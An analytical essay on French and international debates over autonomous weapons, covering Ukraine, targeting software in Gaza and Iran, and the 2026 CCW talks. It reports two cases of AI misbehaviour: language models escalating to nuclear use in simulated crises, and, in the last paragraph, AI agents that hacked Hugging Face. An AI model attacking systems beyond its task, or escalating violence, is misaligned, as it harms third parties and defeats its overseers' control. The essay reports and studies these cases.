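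The reply about legal limits is a good one, but it makes the case depend almost entirely on those limits rather than on the distinction. A drone that searches a stretch of open sea for ten minutes and one that searches a province for a week could both count as SALIA, as long as neither changes its own rules. The first drone's commander has a fair idea of what it will hit, while the second's has almost none. De Rochegonde called for limits on area, time and targets but did not say how large an area or how long a search would be too much.

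The argument about enemies gives France good reason to develop jammers, interceptors and automatic defences against missiles, and de Rochegonde herself recommended better electronic and cyber countermeasures. But it doesn't show that France needs a weapon that looks for people to attack on its own, because if an enemy uses such a weapon, a French copy isn't necessarily the best defence against it.

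## The case for binding limits, and where the two sides part

France accepts partly autonomous weapons because a person stays in command of them. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who now runs IFRI's technology centre, supported that policy in *Deus ex machina* in 2022. She published a book, *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, in 2024. In a 2026 article, she doubts that the person in command can still do the job properly. The article appeared in *Politique étrangère*, so it doesn't represent the views of the Center or Ultima Ratio.

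### Robots in Ukraine, software in Gaza and Iran

De Roucy-Rochegonde begins with President Volodymyr Zelensky's announcement on 13 April 2026 that, for the first time in history, an army had captured an enemy position using only robots and drones. Two months later, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers during a 2024 test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

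The test matters more than the assault, because robots can carry out an assault by remote control, each with an operator watching a screen a few kilometres back. If Kokhanovskyy is right about the test, weapons that de Roucy-Rochegonde described as non-existent in 2022 were killing people two years later. But a manufacturer has reasons to overstate what its technology can do, and "fully autonomous" may only mean that nobody approved the final attack. De Roucy-Rochegonde's definition also required that nobody could supervise or stop the weapon.

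The French army expects its first robotic combat unit by the summer of 2027, under a project named Pendragon. The unit should have about fifteen ground robots and sixty aerial drones, and de Roucy-Rochegonde writes that they will be able to carry out missions in complete autonomy. That could mean the robots navigate and divide up tasks on their own while an officer still authorises fire. If complete autonomy includes the decision to fire, it is hard to reconcile with France's rejection of SALA.

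The rest of her evidence concerns software that recommends targets to people. Journalists who investigated Lavender, a program Israel used in Gaza, reported that operators had only a few dozen seconds to approve each target. The Israeli army denied that Lavender chose targets and described it as a database for analysts.

In the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026, forces using the Maven Smart System hit more than 900 targets in twelve hours. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International traced the strike to intelligence that was out of date, which no AI program had detected.

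De Roucy-Rochegonde sees automation bias in both cases, meaning that people trusted the machine's answer when they should have checked it. Gaza fits that description better than Minab. Old information misled armies long before AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Washington blamed faulty maps and databases. Blaming automation bias for Minab would require knowing that somebody had the time and means to check the building but relied on the software instead.

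### Has the nature of war changed?

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz held that war has a fixed nature as a violent contest of wills for a political purpose, full of chance and friction. Its character changes with the weapons and the period. De Roucy-Rochegonde asks which of the two AI is changing, and she presents the case for continuity generously. A soldier from the Somme would recognise the trenches in Ukraine. Armies used the field telegraph and radar to gain speed before AI. Predictions that the machine gun would end attacks and that the atomic bomb would make war obsolete both failed.

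She still concludes that AI changes the nature of war, because it changes the people who wage it. She argues that operators receive more information than anyone could follow. They know roughly what kinds of intelligence the software uses but can't tell which details led it to a particular target, so they tend to approve its proposals without judging them. Their judgement then fades for lack of practice. As evidence, she cites studies in which heavy users of GPS made less use of the part of the brain that handles spatial memory. In the end, the human will that Clausewitz put at the centre of war is reduced to approving what a system proposes. She also sees a moral loss, because the soldier's licence to kill has traditionally rested on a shared risk of death, and a robot takes no such risk.

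The first half of this is plausible, but the second half doesn't follow from it. A driver who is lost without GPS still decides where to go. Governments chose to attack Iran, and Ukraine chose to resist Russia, for political reasons that didn't come from software. In Clausewitz's terms, the change looks more like one in war's character than in its nature. But the case for limits doesn't depend on settling this question, because a state could require a minimum time for checking a target even if it thought war hadn't changed since On War was published in 1832.

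Her position has changed since 2022, though less than her change of tone suggests. She already listed blind trust and lost skills as risks then, but she wanted France to adopt the technology quickly. Those risks are now central to her argument, which she has also widened from weapons to the whole process that leads to a strike.

She has not turned against military AI. In an IFRI briefing, *L'Europe face au tournant de la DefTech*, Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (February 2026) wrote that AI-enhanced systems had proved themselves in Ukraine and that armies would use them more. They urged Europe to combine the solidity of its large arms groups with the agility of its start-ups. Her article in the journal ends without proposing a treaty, though she supplies many of the premises that a supporter of binding limits would need.

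### The talks in Geneva

States discuss those limits under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members and works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. France started the discussion by proposing and chairing the first informal meeting of experts in 2014, which 87 states attended (*Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, 2020). By 2016, attendance had grown to 95 states, which agreed on their first joint recommendations. Progress then slowed. In December 2021, the convention's sixth review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding text, which Bannenberg (2022), in *Encadrement des robots tueurs*, called a missed opportunity.

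The seventh conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026. *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an IFRI editorial published on the eve of the conference, called it a "moment of truth" for the convention. After more than a decade of talks, the members had to decide whether to open negotiations on a multilateral instrument. The editorial set out the balance of power, the possible scenarios and France's room for manoeuvre.

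On one side, UN secretary-general António Guterres had told the General Assembly in September that killer robots had no place in tomorrow's world. The International Committee of the Red Cross (CICR in French) agreed that rules were needed. In an August appeal, CICR (2026) pointed out that a detailed draft already existed and that more and more countries were ready to negotiate. It argued that the risks would be much harder to control once armies had deployed these weapons widely. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Un traité mondial est nécessaire pour combattre la menace des armes autonomes*, warned that failure in Geneva would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

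The main opponents were the United States, Russia and Israel. On Friday 20 November, *La Russie bloque à l'ONU l'ouverture de négociations sur les armes autonomes* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Russia was blocking the start of negotiations. The talks ran into Saturday, when the members agreed to begin drafting an instrument. *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that they have until 2028 to prepare the text and that its rules may be optional.

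The editorial had presented a choice between opening negotiations and not opening them, and the members chose something in between. They will write rules, which is more than they agreed to do in 2021, but they put off deciding whether those rules will be binding. Haski (2026), in *L'impossibilité d'interdire les robots tueurs, un échec de l'humanité*, called the result a failure. He is right that it bans nothing, but it gives supporters of a treaty a deadline and a text to argue over, and a weak result in 2028 might lead them to seek a treaty outside the CCW. After the CCW produced disappointing rules on landmines in 1996, a group of states negotiated a full ban elsewhere the following year. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, had already listed a change of forum among the options for 2026.

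France could accept several of these outcomes. Since 2022 it has joined Germany and others in promoting a two-tier approach that would ban weapons outside human control and regulate the rest. Such a text would probably not affect Pendragon. France would find it much harder to back one that required a human choice before every strike.

### Human control at machine speed

Hardly any government says it wants to give up human control, so the dispute is about what counts as control. EGE's *Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, a report from a Paris school of economic intelligence, describes SALA as weapons that attack without "sufficient" human intervention, a definition that depends almost entirely on what counts as sufficient.

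The strikes on Iran averaged one every 48 seconds over those twelve hours. This rate doesn't show how long anyone thought about each target, because many teams can work in parallel and planners may have picked some targets weeks before. The reports about Lavender are better evidence because they concern how targets were checked.

De Roucy-Rochegonde expects worse if two powers with equally good AI fight each other. Each side's systems would treat the other's reaction as a new threat and respond to it, and whichever side stopped to consult a human would fall behind. Leaders might have only minutes to hesitate, where Kennedy and Khrushchev had days in 1962. She supports this with an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had three language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and after an enemy strike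 the models tried to de-escalate only 18% of the time. The experiment is a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but it is much weaker evidence about drones, which run on different software and have a far narrower job.

Speed also matters more for some tasks than for others. Few people object to a ship's gun firing on its own at an incoming missile, because the missile carries no one. An attack on a supply depot can usually wait a minute. The two sides could probably agree to let weapons act at machine speed against missiles and drones, and to slow down where people may die. Jamming would remain a hard case, as with the French drone that loses its link twelve minutes into its mission.

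Armies could test much of this by showing operators a stream of recommended targets that includes planted mistakes, varying the time allowed, and counting how many mistakes the operators catch. If operators catch nearly all of them in thirty seconds, de Roucy-Rochegonde is too pessimistic. If they miss many even with ten minutes, requiring a minimum checking time won't help much, and the case for banning some uses outright becomes stronger.

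### Rivals who ignore the rules

*Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant* (2026) reports the American delegation's objection that a binding treaty would leave the field open to adversaries who ignore it.

The record of earlier bans is mixed. In 1995 the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and the ban has largely held, but blinding lasers were never very useful. Landmines are useful, and none of those three powers joined the 1997 ban on them. That ban still cut production and trade for many years, until Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left it because they feared a Russian invasion. Autonomous weapons look more like mines in this respect, because an army that expects heavy jamming has a strong reason to want them.

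They are also harder to inspect than either, because a satellite photograph would not show whether a crew has set a drone's software to wait for approval. A treaty might require weapons to keep tamper-proof records of who authorised what, but a government would have to let outsiders read them. Two friendly armies could cheaply test whether such inspections can work without giving away secrets. Until somebody tries this, the American objection is strong against a treaty that relies on trust.

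It is weaker against limits in general, because armed groups matter as well as governments. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that 469 armed groups used drones in attacks in 2025, whereas ten had access to armed drones in 2010. These groups won't sign any agreement, but they buy parts and copy designs, so what states allow companies to make and sell affects them too.

Companies can also impose limits. In March 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over its red lines on military use. De Roucy-Rochegonde treats the dispute as a problem for sovereignty, since a private firm had in effect held a veto over how a state could use a military tool. A supporter of limits might welcome the company's refusal to give way but worry that the government punished it.

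### Whether existing law is enough

Loupia's claim that weapons able to kill without a human decision would escape all international rules for at least two more years goes too far. CCW members agreed in 2019 that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm and do everything feasible to check a target. Russia and the United States have long argued that these duties are enough.

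The duties are real, but they are vague on questions that autonomy makes important, such as whether a person has to look at each target or how large an area a drone may search alone. Two honest military lawyers could review the same weapon and disagree. Several governments could test this by giving their lawyers the same weapon and mission plan and publishing the answers. Close agreement would support the view that existing law is enough. States keep most of their weapon reviews secret, so outsiders can't currently tell how closely their lawyers agree.

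New rules could also miss much of the problem. Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026) describes autonomy at every stage of an attack, from observation and identification to target selection and the strike. A treaty that covered only weapons that strike without approval would not apply to Lavender and Maven, because a person approves the strikes they help plan. De Roucy-Rochegonde's most disturbing evidence therefore supports rules on targeting software at least as much as a ban on autonomous weapons, but the Geneva talks are mainly about the weapons.

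### Who answers for an error

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons create situations in which someone dies wrongly and no person can fairly be blamed. De Roucy-Rochegonde applies this to Minab, where the blame could fall on the operator who authorised the strike, the algorithm that proposed it, the engineer who trained the model or whoever supplied the outdated information. She sees a void here, because no court can try the only "agent" that selected the target. La Grande Conversation's *Tuer sans décider* (2026) adds that the criminal law of war works partly through fear of trial, which a program can't feel.

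Minab is an awkward example here because, by her own account, a person authorised the strike. The gap in accountability also predates AI. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined sixteen of its members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that they had not known the building was a hospital. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so honest mistakes tend not to be prosecuted, whether a person or a machine makes them.

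AI could still widen the responsibility gap by giving everyone in the chain a reasonable excuse. A rule that made one commander answerable for each attack, and required a record of what that commander knew, would narrow the gap without banning anything. It would be fair only if the commander could predict roughly what the weapon would do. An open inquiry into Minab would show how serious the gap already is. If it found that everyone had acted sensibly on the information on their screens, even though 168 people died, it would be hard to deny the responsibility void that de Roucy-Rochegonde describes.

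### AI risks beyond the battlefield

IFRI does cover dangers from AI outside war, mostly through its technology centre and with considerable suspicion of the companies that warn about them. Pajot (2024), in *Les risques de l'IA*, studied how people talk about these risks, and *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* dealt with global rules for AI ahead of the Paris summit of February 2025. Pajot (2026), in the October briefing *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, discussed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He blamed it above all on OpenAI's inadequate security settings. When the largest AI companies then jointly called for a pause and regulation, he saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules to protect their own position. The suspicion is reasonable, but poor settings explain only how the agents were able to attack another company,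 not why they did so.
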